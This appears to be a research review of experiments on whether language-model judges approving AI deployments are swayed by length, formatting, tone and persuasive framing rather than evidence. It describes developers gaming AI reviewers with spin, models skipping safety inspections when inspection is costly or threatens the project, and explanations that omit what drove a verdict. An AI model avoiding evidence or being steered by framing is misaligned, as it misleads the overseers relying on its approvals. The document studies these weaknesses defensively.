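| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | +0.76 |
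| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | +0.72 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | +0.10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | +0.68 |

Llama and the Gemini models preferred padded answers, even though the padding added no content. Claude may have slightly preferred the unpadded ones, although with 50 pairs its score of −0.12 could be chance. In another 25 pairs, Soumik compared a complete answer with a version cut to about 40% of its length. All five models preferred the complete answer at least 88% of the time, so they did favor extra length when it added content.

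Formatting strongly affected every model except GPT-4o. On 30 of the pairs, GPT-4o chose the markdown version 53% of the time, and the other four models chose it 73% to 97% of the time. Two people who judged the same pairs chose it 57% of the time on average, though two people are too few to estimate the human rate precisely. Some preference for markdown may be reasonable, since headings and bullets can make an answer easier to read, but those four models chose it more often than the two people did.

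Formatting would probably affect the verdict on a single document less than these numbers suggest, because the two answers differed only in formatting. Similarly, the apologies that Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant tested changed GPT-4 Turbo's verdicts far less once the replies also differed in other ways.

A harder test is whether a cue can make a model choose the worse of two answers. Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Toward robust LLM-based judges*, using pairs of chatbot replies that people had already compared. A model rewrote both replies in each pair, adding a cue such as bold headings to the worse reply and removing it from the better one. The table shows how often six judges then changed a correct verdict.

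| Judge | Length (%) | Formatting (%) | Assertive tone (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 66.0 | 41.1 | 35.3 |
| Qwen3-8B | 41.2 | 22.4 | 17.7 |
| o4-mini | 30.5 | 13.7 | 10.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 22.5 | 17.6 | 11.6 |
| Kimi K2 | 13.0 | 12.2 | 9.0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 11.2 | 22.1 | 5.9 |

The stronger models resisted better, and for all six judges an assertive tone had less effect than length or formatting. But these flip rates count only verdicts that were initially right, so any random change looks like harm. The same selection effect made low scores rise in the study of conference papers. Across all twelve cues in the benchmark, Claude 3.7 Sonnet switched from right to wrong 384 times but from wrong to right 291 times, so its accuracy over 4,504 pairs fell by only 2 percentage points. GPT-3.5 Turbo was clearly susceptible, since it switched from right to wrong 1,087 times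 and from wrong to right 118 times, a loss of over 21 points.

The benchmark's filtering may also have lowered the figures. Zhou, Huang and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro judge each rewritten pair and kept only those where it still agreed with the original human verdict, to make sure that the rewriting had not reversed which reply was better. Gemini 2.5 Pro strongly preferred markdown in Soumik's test, so the filter may have discarded some of the pairs in which formatting was most persuasive.

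Expressing doubt again seems to lower acceptance more than expressing confidence raises it. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) added phrases such as "I'm not sure, but" to answers without changing whether they were correct. Llama-3-8B accepted 95% of one set of correct answers without these phrases, but only 48% with them. The larger Llama-3-70B's acceptance rate fell only from 95% to 92%. Adding confident phrases did not raise either model's acceptance rate, and human judges ignored both kinds of phrase.

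### When style hardly mattered

An older experiment seems to contradict much of this. Wan, Wallace and Klein (2024), in *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?*, collected disputed questions, such as whether aspartame is linked to cancer, along with passages from real websites that supported each answer. A model read one passage for "yes" and one for "no", then had to answer using only those two. A passage's *win rate* was how often the model sided with it.

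Readability and variety of vocabulary had no relation to the win rate. Wan and colleagues then had a model edit the passages, such as by adding scientific references, making the tone more objective or using more technical language. They compared these edits with a neutral one that added "Thanks for reading!" at the end. Most style changes did no better than the neutral edit, and some did worse. But adding a line at the top saying that the text was about the question raised the win rate substantially, as did a sentence that made the passage's position obvious.

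The results disagree partly because the tasks differed. Wan and colleagues asked for a fact about the world, so a passage's style was at most a clue to its reliability. A conference reviewer has to grade the document itself, partly on how significant its contribution seems. The passages Wan and colleagues used also disagreed in substance, so the models could choose between them on much besides style, whereas Soumik's pairs differed only in style.

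The way of measuring matters too. A yes-or-no answer changes only if an edit pushes the model past the point of indecision, while a score can register a small push. Wan and colleagues found an even more basic problem when they asked models to rate how convincing each passage was from 1 to 5. The ratings had little relation to which passages won. So an experiment that asks a model how persuasive it finds a dossier may say little about whether the model would approve it. (The models in this study included Llama 2 and an early version of GPT-4, and current models may know their own reactions better.)

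"Style" also covers very different edits. The edits that failed in this experiment changed the manner of a passage, while those that worked added an explanation of how the passage was relevant to the question. Emphasizing the evidence in a conference paper is similar, because it makes clear to the reviewer which comparison matters and what it shows. Vocabulary hardly mattered in either experiment. If this reading is right, the two experiments largely agree, and much of the effect of framing comes from making the desired conclusion easy to find. Nobody has tested this directly, and it doesn't explain why cautious claims count so heavily against conference papers.

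### Which effects should carry over to safety dossiers?

The effect of emphasis is the most likely to carry over to deployment approvals. Safety dossiers and conference papers are both long technical documents that a model reads on its own to decide whether the results support the claims. The reviewer models in that experiment were also fairly recent. Emphasis should matter less when approval depends on a numerical limit, since no wording can bring an upper bound of 0.75% below the hospital's 0.1%. It can matter more when the reviewer has to judge how much a set of tests proves, as in DeepMind's safety case, where eleven tests amounted to about three.

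If models favor text that directly addresses the question, a developer could benefit from repeating the approval criteria in its headings. The heading "The system misses fewer than 0.1% of emergencies" might persuade a model more than "Test results", even if the test described below it included only 400 patients, too few to establish that rate.

Spin is also a concern in safety dossiers because a developer with a disappointing main result has good reason to write about something else. If the triage team can't show that its system meets the limit, it could report that waiting times fell and nurses liked the system, then conclude that it is "a valuable addition to emergency care". All of this may be true without answering the hospital's question. The models that Yun and colleagues tested accepted similar reasoning about cancer drugs, but they were giving ratings without a stated standard. A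 prompt that names the 0.1% limit makes the change of subject easier to notice.

The results on scope are harder to apply to deployment approvals. Tying a finding to the settings tested may be mere modesty in a conference paper, but in a dossier, a phrase like "in adult patients at two hospitals" marks the limits of the evidence. If the hospital considering deployment treats children, a model may be right to approve the narrower version less often. To test framing alone, both versions would have to state the same limits, with only one emphasizing them.

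The figures for length and formatting come from short replies, mostly by older models, and from side-by-side comparisons that a deployment reviewer seldom makes. They are therefore poor estimates of how many approvals would change, but they justify testing both cues on whichever model will do the reviewing, especially as models respond differently to padding. Length could also matter because a model may overlook a fact in a very long dossier, an effect that padding a short reply cannot reveal. An experimenter could test this by reporting the same missed emergencies on page 3 of a short dossier and on page 300 of a padded one.

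## What have tests of deployment decisions and safety documents found?

Researchers have tested models on deployment decisions and safety documents as well as on stand-ins such as conference papers. A search of recent preprints found no experiment that varies both the evidence and the framing of a safety dossier. The closest test of a deployment decision examines an earlier step, whether the model requests the evidence before it approves.

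### Do models look before they deploy?

*Do Frontier Models Seek Safety Evidence Before Acting?* (Tafveez, 2026) introduces SAFE, a benchmark in which a model takes a job such as clinical director and decides whether to deploy an AI system. The systems assist with emergency triage, detect fraud, moderate online content, patch software or screen drugs. The model can either inspect the available safety evidence or deploy at once. If it inspects, it receives a finding and must then halt the deployment, deploy, or deploy after a partial fix. A successful deployment earns 100 points, a failure after launch loses 150, and halting earns nothing.

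The 900 scenarios combine the five systems with three probabilities that inspection will reveal a problem, four levels of severity, five costs of inspecting and three descriptions of the evidence. Each of the four models responded to every scenario five times. The table shows how often they inspected when the prompt offered a named report.

| Model | All scenarios (%) | Lowest severity (%) | Highest severity (%) | 10% chance of a problem (%) | 70% chance of a problem (%) |
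| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 96 | 85 | near 100 | near 100 | near 100 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 72 | 51 | 98 | 60 | 81 |
| GPT-5.5 | 68 | 39 | near 100 | 60 | 74 |
| o3 | 48 | 15 | 89 | 40 | 53 |

At the lowest severity, the prompt describes past problems as documentation errors that affected no users and needed no repair. At the highest, it describes them as systematic bias against a protected group, with error rates 34% above normal. Tafveez points out that the highest level therefore introduces discrimination and legal risk as well as greater harm.

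Tafveez emphasizes that severity affected the models much more than probability did, even though nearly all their explanations weighed costs against benefits. But the point values alone would produce much of this difference. Let *p* be the chance of a problem and *c* the points deducted for inspecting, and suppose any problem would make the deployment fail. A model that deploys without inspecting scores 100(1 − *p*) − 150*p* points on average. One that inspects, and halts if it finds a problem, averages 100(1 − *p*) − *c*. Inspecting therefore gains an average of 150*p* − *c* points.

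| Chance of a problem | Free inspection | Cost of 10 | Cost of 30 | Cost of 60 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | +15 | +5 | −15 | −45 |
| 40% | +60 | +50 | +30 | 0 |
| 70% | +105 | +95 | +75 | +45 |

If a problem would never cause a failure, inspecting can't gain any points, however likely the problem is. Suppose a model aims only to maximize points, and treats problems at the two higher severity levels as certain failures and those at the two lower levels as harmless. Averaged over these costs and all severity levels, its inspection rate would rise by only 25 percentage points as the chance of a problem rose from 10% to 70%. From the lowest to the highest severity, it would rise by roughly 60 to 75 percentage points. The inspection rates of the three models that had room to change rose by 13 to 21 percentage points with probability, which is not far below 25. This standard is rough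 because the prompts don't state how often a problem leads to failure.

Charging points for inspection also had a large effect. In a follow-up with 50 selected scenarios, all four models always inspected when there was no charge and inspecting had no consequences. A charge of 60 points reduced the inspection rate to 72% for Opus, 33% for GPT-5.5, 32% for Sonnet and 18% for o3.

Tafveez also tested whether models avoid learning about problems that they would then have to fix. In one test, models lost no points for inspecting but had to fix any problem they found, which might delay or cancel the project. o3 inspected 40% of the time. When the prompt kept this duty but didn't mention delay or cancellation, o3 inspected 86% of the time, so the threat to the project seems to have deterred it more than the duty did. GPT-5.5 and Opus still inspected every time. When models lost 60 points for inspecting,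 adding the duty and the threat made these two models inspect more often, and GPT-5.5's rate rose from 33% to 55%. Tafveez suggests that the language of obligation makes an inspection look like standard procedure, but did not test this separately.

When a finding called for a halt, Opus and Sonnet always halted, GPT-5.5 did so 94% of the time and o3 88%. Across all the cases each model inspected, Opus halted in 53%, o3 in 71% and Sonnet in 74%. Tafveez concludes that seeking evidence and acting cautiously on it are separate traits, but the models had not seen the same findings. Opus inspected almost every scenario, and half of the scenarios contain a problem that calls for a halt, so a perfect reviewer inspecting the same cases would have halted about 52% of the time. o3 skipped most of the trivial cases, so a larger share of its findings were serious.

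When GPT-5.5, o3 and Opus chose partial fixes, they usually didn't name a specific action that anyone could later check. A hospital that received such an approval would not know what it had to do before switching the system on.

The problems described in SAFE's findings vary in severity, but the prompt always presents them as fact. The benchmark therefore doesn't test whether a model would notice that a reassuring report is based on 400 test cases instead of 6,000.

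### A change of wording that did little and a lot

SAFE comes closest to testing framing with its three descriptions of the evidence. In one, the model may inspect a named document, such as a clinical validation report. In another, the model may search the project's records for such a report, which may or may not be there. The vaguest offers only old project records and background materials.

Changing the description did not change whether the model inspected in 74% to 97% of matched scenarios, depending on the model and the two descriptions. Tafveez also took 25 cases per model in which the model had skipped the vague records. But when offered a report instead, the models switched to inspecting in 48% to 80% of these cases.

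Both results can be true because they describe different sets of cases. Tafveez chose the 25 from scenarios where the model had already inspected less often with the vague description than with a report. Suppose a change of wording alters the decision in 30 of 300 scenarios, so 90% stay the same. If an experimenter repeats the change on 25 of those 30 and 15 flip, the flip rate is 60%. A hospital that wants to know how many of its decisions depend on the wording needs the 10% rate from the full set.

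Even among the selected cases, some of the switches may be regression to the mean, because Tafveez chose cases in which the model had inspected unusually little. A model that inspects half the time whatever the wording will also inspect in about half the reruns of cases it skipped, so a flip rate of 48% could occur without any effect of wording. Tafveez does not report rerunning the selected cases with the vague description, which would show how often the model switches by chance.

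Higher flip rates can arise in the same way. Opus inspected 96% of the time with a named report, so on a second try it might well inspect in many cases it had skipped once. This may also be why raising the stated probability to 70% reversed 66% of Opus's selected skips, but at most 30% of any other model's. The wording probably has some effect, since models across the full benchmark tended to inspect least when the evidence was vague, but the full benchmark is a better guide to the size of that effect than the selected skips.

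The change also went beyond wording. The vague description has no report, so Tafveez had to rewrite the sentences about probability and severity. The statement that 40% of clinical validation reports contain "actionable issues" became one that 40% of similar record reviews reveal "actionable concerns". The chance of finding a problem is the same, but a clinical validation report is clearly about the system. The vague prompt includes a warning that the materials may contain nothing relevant and a statement that the model may "spend time" on them, which suggests an extra burden. A careful clinical director could reasonably prefer the report. Tafveez acknowledges that presentation alone can't account for the difference.

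This wording also describes an offer of evidence that the model hasn't yet read. To measure a framing gap, SAFE would have to present the same finding in both plain and persuasive language, but it has only one wording for each.

### Do the models' reasons match what changed their decisions?

Tafveez also recorded whether the models' explanations mentioned each change to a scenario. The table includes only selected cases, so its flip rates describe decisions that the change had a good chance of affecting.

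| Change | Decisions that switched (%) | New explanations that mentioned it (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Inspection becomes free | 91–100 | 97–100 |
| The possible problem becomes more serious | 79–100 | 84–100 |
| A report replaces the vague records | 48–80 | 20–68 |
| The chance of a problem rises to 70% (Sonnet only) | 30 | 92–97 |
| The problem found becomes harder to fix | 100 | 100 |

In the bottom row, every model halted the deployment when a fact in the finding changed and gave the new fact as a reason, which is encouraging. The explanations were least informative about the switch from vague records to a report. Many decisions changed with that switch, but models often didn't mention it.

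That omission may not be concealment. The model saw only the new version, so it could not know that the evidence had once been vague. A price is also easier to name than the way something is described. Sonnet's frequent mentions of probability are not necessarily misleading either. It may have considered the number and correctly decided that it didn't affect the choice, because even a 70% chance of a harmless documentation error is no reason to pay for an inspection.

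The explanations did not help distinguish the models. A labeling model classified at least 92% of the reasons for inspecting and 99% of the reasons for skipping as weighing expected costs and benefits, although Opus inspected twice as often as o3. The labeling rules partly explain this, because they counted almost any comparison and every prompt contained points and probabilities to compare. Another category, "rationalization", covered 98% to 99% of the explanations for going ahead after a finding, including o3's accurate remark that a documentation error did not affect users. The label therefore identifies explanations that contain an argument about the finding, whether or not the argument is good.

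Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026), in *Faithful or Fabricated?*, tested explanations by keeping the texts fixed and changing their labels. Most tests used two summaries of the same document that one model had written as paraphrases of each other, so there was no good reason to prefer either. Five small open models judged each pair without labels, with labels crediting one summary to a language model and the other to an older kind of program, with those labels swapped, and with a credible-looking badge that carried no information.

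In one test, the judges gave a verdict with the swapped labels and then saw the original labels. Under a simple prompt, they changed 76% to 85% of their verdicts. But the swapped labels alone had barely moved verdicts in the direction those labels favored, and Tapwal and colleagues report no comparison in which they asked the judges again without new labels. Some judges may have changed a verdict only because someone questioned it.

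The explanations also changed when the verdict stayed the same. Tapwal and colleagues report an average distance of 0.75 to 0.81 between the explanations with and without labels, on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1. They define distance as (1 − *s*)/2, where *s* is a similarity score between −1 and 1, so a distance of 0.75 requires a similarity of −0.5, which is very unlikely for two explanations of the same choice. The reported figures may instead be the share of explanations that changed by more than a set amount, a measure the paper also defines.

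The distances in the tests of tone are more believable, at 0.13 to 0.18 under the simple prompt. Making one summary more assertive moved about 4% to 11% of verdicts toward it, and between 48% and 67% of the explanations then used language that fitted the added confidence. These results are consistent with the behavior Tapwal and colleagues were looking for, in which judges favor an assertive tone but their explanations describe it as precision. However, any change to a prompt can alter the wording of an explanation, and the paper gives no confidence intervals.

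A judge can even write down the evidence against its verdict and then disregard it. In *Cherry-pick Override* (2026), judges listed the evidence for and against a factual claim, then gave a verdict with the list in front of them. When the evidence conflicted and a judge nonetheless took one side, its own list usually included evidence for the other side. (For two open models this was less common, at 47% and 35% of such verdicts.)

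Explanations are still useful for finding out what a model noticed. If a model rejects the triage system and writes that the test covered only 400 emergencies, a person can check whether it read the number correctly. The explanation may also point to a flaw that the person missed. But it can't rule out that the dossier's hesitant tone also influenced the decision.

### Rating documents against the EU AI Act

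SAFE describes each finding in a few sentences. *AIReg-Bench* (Marino, Hunter and colleagues, 2026) uses longer documents, like those a developer might write to show that a high-risk AI system complies with the European Union's AI Act. The Act requires an assessment before such a system goes on the market.

GPT-4.1-mini wrote 120 excerpts about fictional systems for eight uses, including hiring, credit scoring and deciding which emergency calls get help first. Each excerpt concerns one article of the Act, on risk management, data, record keeping, human oversight, or accuracy and security. Marino and colleagues steered a third of the excerpts toward compliance and gave the others a subtle violation. Three people from a team of six with legal training rated each excerpt from 1 (very low probability of compliance) to 5 (very high). Ten models rated the same excerpts with nearly the same instructions.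 The table compares six of the models' scores with the median human score.

| Model | Same score (%) | Higher score (%) | Lower score (%) | Agreement (maximum 1) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60.0 | 10.0 | 30.0 | 0.863 |
| GPT-5 | 57.5 | 16.7 | 25.8 | 0.849 |
| Grok 4 | 58.3 | 30.8 | 10.8 | 0.829 |
| GPT-4o | 52.5 | 42.5 | 5.0 | 0.775 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 46.7 | 20.0 | 33.3 | 0.772 |
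| o3 mini | 44.2 | 54.2 | 1.7 | 0.624 |

The agreement score corrects for chance and counts large differences more heavily than small ones. Gemini 2.5 Pro did best, coming within one point of the human median on 113 of the 120 excerpts. The weaker models' most common fault was leniency. o3 mini rated more than half of the excerpts above the human median and almost none below it. Models released since 2025 may do better.

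Telling GPT-4o to be "harsh but fair" reduced its average overscoring from 0.46 to 0.13 points, but its agreement with the experts also fell, from 0.775 to 0.722. It became stricter without getting better at telling good documents from bad ones. Withholding the text of the law lowered its agreement further, to 0.654, so the model made some use of that text.

The human scores are an imperfect standard for judging the models. One credit-scoring excerpt received a 1 and two 5s, and two of the six annotators leaned strongly in opposite directions. Marino and colleagues therefore also ran a statistical test of whether a model could replace a human annotator, using 60 excerpts and three annotators. Gemini 2.5 Pro passed the test for all three annotators, GPT-5 and Grok 4 each passed for two, and the other seven models passed for none.

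One excerpt describes a system that predicts traffic hazards. Suburbs and poorer districts had about 35% of the road network but supplied less than 12% of the incident reports, and the system scored incidents there as 17% less risky on average. The developer tried to correct the imbalance, did not fully succeed, and added a warning for users. The annotators scored the excerpt 2, 3 and 3. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored it 3, with the explanation that the document covered the required procedures thoroughly but the problem remained unsolved.

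However, the developer in this excerpt discloses the flaw, with figures. Marino and colleagues told GPT-4.1-mini not to base violations on lies or missing details, so the reviewer mainly has to recognize that a disclosed practice breaks the rule. A real developer might leave out the 12% figure, and models are poor at noticing omissions, as Fox and colleagues found with medical notes.

The instructions also required sober, concrete prose with no claims of legal compliance. This keeps the style fairly constant, which helps in comparing evidence but prevents the benchmark from measuring a framing gap. Marino and colleagues warn that developers could manipulate their documentation to get a better assessment from a model. Testing that would require persuasive versions of the same excerpts.

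### Reviewing assurance cases

The study by Yu and colleagues more closely resembles a formal safety review. It had models review *assurance cases*, which include safety cases and similar arguments about security or reliability. The four cases covered a system that keeps cars in their lane, part of Baidu's self-driving software, a pump that gives patients pain relief, and an instant-messaging server. Four models each reviewed every case five times for each combination of four criteria and three kinds of prompt, producing 960 reviews.

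The models' average ratings fell between 2.5 and 3.75 on a scale from 1 (best) to 5, but the models hardly agreed on individual ratings. Their agreement ranged from −0.16 to 0.15, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. This measure is strict because it treats a 2 and a 3 as just as different as a 1 and a 5. It can also be near zero when every reviewer gives nearly everything a middling score. The ratings would then barely distinguish the cases, which is also a problem for anyone basing an approval on them.

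Yu and colleagues had no expert reviews to compare with the models' reviews. Two of the researchers agreed on grading guidelines, and one of them graded all 960 reviews for how informative, factually correct and useful they were. DeepSeek-R1 got the best grades, but these measured the quality of its comments, not whether its ratings were right.

The pump's safety case includes an unsupported claim that the design prevents dangerous overdoses. DeepSeek-R1 flagged this and asked for test results or a hazard analysis. Gemini 2.0 Flash flagged it too, but wrongly made the same complaint about a claim on underdoses, which did have evidence. Gemini apparently confused the two claims because they had the same label in the diagram. The models also overlooked some unsupported claims, referred to parts of a case that did not exist, and objected to documents they had not been given. With the simplest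 prompt, three of the four models tended to give generic advice.

These unsupported claims could have allowed a rough test of whether the models respond to missing support. The messaging server's case also had some, because its publishers left parts out to save space. If the models were sensitive to such gaps, they should have rated these two cases below more complete ones. But Yu and colleagues averaged the ratings over all four cases, so the published tables don't allow that comparison. They also did not vary the wording of the cases.

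Other researchers have tested whether models can find the doubts that a reviewer should raise. Bloomfield (2025), in *People struggle to produce good assurance cases… ..would AI do any better?*, asked ChatGPT and Gemini Pro for defeaters (reasons for doubt) to the claims in a real project report. They found many but missed the one he considered most important, though they identified its general type. He also warned that the models are persuasive and that using them can displace a reviewer's own thinking.

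Bloomfield tried to estimate the total number of defeaters with a method that biologists use to count fish. If two lists contain *n*₁ and *n*₂ defeaters and have *m* in common, the estimated total is *n*₁ × *n*₂ / *m*. For example, two lists of 40 with 23 in common suggest a total of about 70. The formula assumes that the lists are independent, but two models with similar training data will tend to find the same defeaters and miss the same ones, which makes the overlap too large and the estimated total too small. Bloomfield described his own estimates as speculative, and they are a poor reason to stop looking for defeaters.

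*Automating Quality Assessment with NLP of LLM-Generated Defeaters* (2026) assessed the quality of 171 AI-written defeaters for two much larger cases, one about a car's cruise control and the other about the protection system of CERN's Large Hadron Collider. One defeater pointed out that the collider's case relied on a single monitoring system to detect dangerous beam losses. That is a substantive doubt, but a model that can raise it when asked for defeaters may still approve the system when asked for a decision. The study did not test for this.

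In *Examining Proposed Uses of LLMs to Produce or Assess Assurance Arguments* (2025), NASA researchers Graydon and Lehman looked for the science behind such uses. According to Yu and colleagues, Graydon and Lehman concluded that a definitive answer needs more research.

Two newer papers address whether evidence is complete, not how persuasively it is presented. *AGO AI Quality Gate* (2026) proposes explicit rules for handling missing evidence when deciding whether to release an AI system that looks up documents before it answers. *DEMM-Bench* (2026) tests whether the records of an AI agent's decision are sufficient to answer a question about its governance. Its standard scoring methods are fixed programs. A language model can be added as an extra judge, but anyone who adds one must report how much its answers vary when it judges the same records again.

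## How should the gaps be computed and read?

The four triage dossiers form a *crossed design*, combining strong or weak evidence with plain or persuasive language. The model reviews each version separately, and the experimenter compares the four approval rates. With only one pair of versions, the experimenter couldn't tell whether persuasive language helps weak dossiers more than strong ones.

### A design from research on human persuasion

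Psychologists were crossing the content of a message with its source by 1980. In an experiment that Chaiken (1980), in *Heuristic Versus Systematic Information Processing*, describes, people read two or six arguments from a likable or an unlikable person. Petty, Cacioppo and Goldman (1981), in *Personal Involvement as a Determinant of Argument-Based Persuasion*, objected that a reader can notice how many arguments there are without thinking about any of them, so the number may work as a surface cue. A later experiment by Petty and Cacioppo supports the objection. According to Wood, Kallgren and Priesler (1985), in *Access to attitude relevant information in memory as a determinant of persuasion*, people who seemed to rely on rules of thumb agreed more with nine arguments than with three. (Another comparison of nine with three, in *Relationship between Involvement in an Issue and Number of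 Arguments*, found no significant overall effect.)

Petty, Cacioppo and Goldman therefore gave every listener eight arguments, kept their total length the same, and varied their quality. They played 145 students a recording in favor of a compulsory exam for final-year students. The strong version cited data, such as test scores that had recovered at universities with the exam. The weak version relied on opinions and anecdotes, such as one about the author's friend, who had taken such an exam and now had a prestigious job. Half the students believed that a national commission of experts had written the report, and half that a high-school class had. Half also heard that the exam might start the following year, and the others that it would start in ten years, after they had left.

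The table shows the students' average support for the exam, in standard deviations.

| Start of the exam | Strong arguments, experts | Strong arguments, school class | Weak arguments, experts | Weak arguments, school class |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Next year | 0.64 | 0.61 | −0.38 | −0.58 |
| In ten years | 0.40 | −0.12 | 0.25 | −0.64 |

Among students who might have to take the exam, strong arguments added about 1.1 to support and an expert source added about 0.1. Among the others, the arguments added 0.3 and the source 0.7. The averages over all the students, 0.72 for arguments and 0.41 for the source, don't show this difference and could suggest that every student weighed both. Petty, Cacioppo and Schumann, in *Central and Peripheral Routes to Advertising Effectiveness*, found a similar pattern with magazine advertisements and celebrity endorsers. A test of deployment reviewers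 should therefore report its gaps for each model, prompt and kind of system before averaging them.

Before anyone uses the method on safety dossiers, it needs a definition of argument strength that doesn't depend on persuasive success. Petty, Cacioppo and Goldman classed arguments as strong if they had produced mostly favorable thoughts in an earlier test, which defines strength partly by persuasive success. *The role of argument quality in the elaboration likelihood model* also reports that edits meant to change an argument's strength changed its valence too, meaning how favorable its content is. The experimenter can instead define strength by, for example, whether the upper bound on the miss rate is below the hospital's limit.

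Students also rated the author as more qualified after strong arguments (7.6 out of 11) than after weak ones (4.9), a larger difference than the author's stated credentials produced (6.8 against 5.7). So if a model calls the dossier with the larger test more authoritative, that doesn't prove the experimenter accidentally changed the tone.

### Four approval rates

Suppose a model reviews all four versions of the dossier for each of 100 invented triage systems. The strong versions report enough test cases to meet the hospital's limit and the weak versions do not, so the model should approve every strong version and reject every weak one.

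| Evidence | Plain framing | Persuasive framing | Framing gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Strong | 80% | 90% | 10 points |
| Weak | 30% | 55% | 25 points |
| **Evidence gap** | 50 points | 35 points | |

Let *A*(*e*, *f*) be the approval rate for evidence *e* in framing *f*. Then

evidence gap in framing *f* = *A*(strong, *f*) − *A*(weak, *f*), and

framing gap for evidence *e* = *A*(*e*, persuasive) − *A*(*e*, plain).

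The average evidence gap is 42.5 points and the average framing gap is 17.5. The *interaction* is the framing gap for weak evidence minus the framing gap for strong evidence, or 25 − 10 = 15 points. It also equals the evidence gap in plain framing minus the evidence gap in persuasive framing, or 50 − 35 = 15. Persuasive framing helps weak dossiers more than strong ones, and so narrows the difference between them.

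The size of each gap depends on how much the experimenter varied the evidence or the framing, so an evidence gap more than twice as large as the framing gap doesn't show that evidence influences this model's approvals more than twice as much. A weak dossier with 2,500 test cases instead of 300 would probably produce a smaller evidence gap, and more extravagant prose might produce a larger framing gap. The heavily hedged conference papers in an earlier section raise the same problem, because the edit that removed confidence was much larger than the edit that added it.

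A fairer comparison expresses the framing gap in units of evidence. The experimenter could test plain dossiers with several sample sizes. If the model approves 30% of plain dossiers with 300 cases and 55% of those with 2,000, persuasive language has done as much for a 300-case dossier as 1,700 more patients would have. (Neither number meets the limit, so all of these approvals are mistakes.)

The interaction depends on the scale. Persuasion raises the approval rate from 30% to 55% for weak dossiers and from 80% to 90% for strong ones, so its effect in percentage points is two and a half times as large for weak dossiers. But it halves the rejections of strong dossiers and cuts those of weak ones by only about a third. A common alternative scale is *log-odds*, the natural logarithm of *p* / (1 − *p*), where *p* is the approval rate. Persuasion adds 1.05 to the log-odds of approval for weak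 dossiers and 0.81 for strong ones, so the contrast mostly disappears. Percentage points are better for counting how many bad systems are approved, but they are a poor guide to whether persuasion affects the model's judgment differently in the two cases.

### Did the model see less, or demand less?

A framing gap can arise because the model has become worse at telling strong dossiers from weak ones, or because it approves strong and weak dossiers alike more readily. Signal detection theory separates these possibilities. It assumes that a reviewer forms an impression of each dossier and approves if the impression is good enough. Impressions of strong and weak dossiers follow bell curves with the same spread, but the curve for weak dossiers has a lower center.

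Let *H* be the approval rate for strong dossiers and *W* the rate for weak ones, and let *z* convert a percentage into a position on the bell curve, so that *z*(50%) = 0 and *z*(84%) is about 1. Then

*d*′ = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*W*), and

*c* = −[*z*(*H*) + *z*(*W*)] / 2.

The quantity *d*′ (d-prime) measures discrimination, the distance between the two curves. The *criterion* *c* measures the approval threshold. It is zero when the model wrongly rejects strong dossiers as often as it wrongly approves weak ones, and negative when it leans toward approval. For the plain dossiers, *z*(80%) is 0.842 and *z*(30%) is −0.524, so *d*′ is 1.37 and *c* is −0.16.

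The last column of the table shows what would have happened if persuasive writing had lowered the threshold by the same amount without changing discrimination.

| | Plain | Persuasive | Lower threshold only |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Strong dossiers approved | 80% | 90% | 92% |
| Weak dossiers approved | 30% | 55% | 51% |
| Discrimination, *d*′ | 1.37 | 1.16 | 1.37 |
| Criterion, *c* | −0.16 | −0.70 | −0.70 |

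The real and hypothetical columns are close, so the change is mainly a lower approval threshold. Even if the model distinguished the dossiers as well as before, a lower threshold alone would produce framing gaps of 12 and 21 points, which would account for 9 points of the observed 15-point interaction. The model's ability to tell strong dossiers from weak ones falls modestly. If it compared a random strong dossier with a random weak one, it would rate the strong one higher 83% of the time in plain language and 79% of the time in persuasive language.

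That loss could also be chance. With 100 verdicts behind each approval rate, and treating the verdicts as independent, the change of 0.21 in *d*′ has a standard error of about 0.29. The change in *c* is 0.54, with a standard error of about 0.14. The experiment has clearly found a lower threshold, but it would need roughly 700 systems to establish a loss of discrimination this small. (Using the same systems in all four versions usually reduces the number.)

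A shift in threshold is still a serious fault, and correcting it with a stricter pass mark would turn away some careful developers because others write persuasively. If the hospital raised the pass mark until the model again approved only 30% of weak, persuasive dossiers, approvals of strong, plain dossiers would fall from 80% to about 58%, on the same assumptions.

If persuasive language makes every dossier look better to the model by the same amount, *d*′ and *c* have the same values as if the model had become less demanding. They describe only the pattern of verdicts, so they can't be used to tell which of the two happened.

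### A threshold shift in code review

The best recent evidence on this distinction comes from computer security. *Words Speak Louder Than Code* (Shahriar, Cai and colleagues, 2026) asked eight models whether pieces of code were safe or vulnerable, keeping the code identical and changing the surrounding prompt. The prompt attributed the code to a distinguished or an inexperienced author, described the task in reassuring or alarming terms, or reported that an earlier check had cleared or faulted the code. Each kind of context came in two wordings.

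For C and C++, the team used 435 vulnerable pieces of code and their 435 harmless counterparts, so they could measure both *recall* (the share of vulnerable code a model flagged) and the *false-positive rate* (the share of harmless code it flagged). If alarming context made a model better at finding faults, recall should rise more than the false-positive rate.

The table shows how many percentage points each rate rose when the context changed from reassuring to alarming. The author was either a principal security engineer who had worked at Google's Project Zero or a newly hired graduate. The statement about consequences mentioned either delays from false alarms or the damage from a security breach.

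| Model | Author: recall | Author: false positives | Costs: recall | Costs: false positives |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.3 | +17.6 | +18.4 | +35.0 | +36.8 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | +16.9 | +16.1 | +19.8 | +23.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +3.8 | +3.4 | +19.9 | +20.6 |
| GPT-5.2 | −4.4 | −5.8 | +21.5 | +21.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −0.7 | −1.6 | +13.6 | +18.7 |

Recall and the false positive rate changed by almost the same amount. Across all 48 combinations of model, context and wording, each extra point of recall came with 0.994 extra points of false positives (95% confidence interval 0.916 to 1.073). In Shahriar and colleagues' interpretation, the context makes a model more or less willing to call code vulnerable without improving its ability to find the fault.

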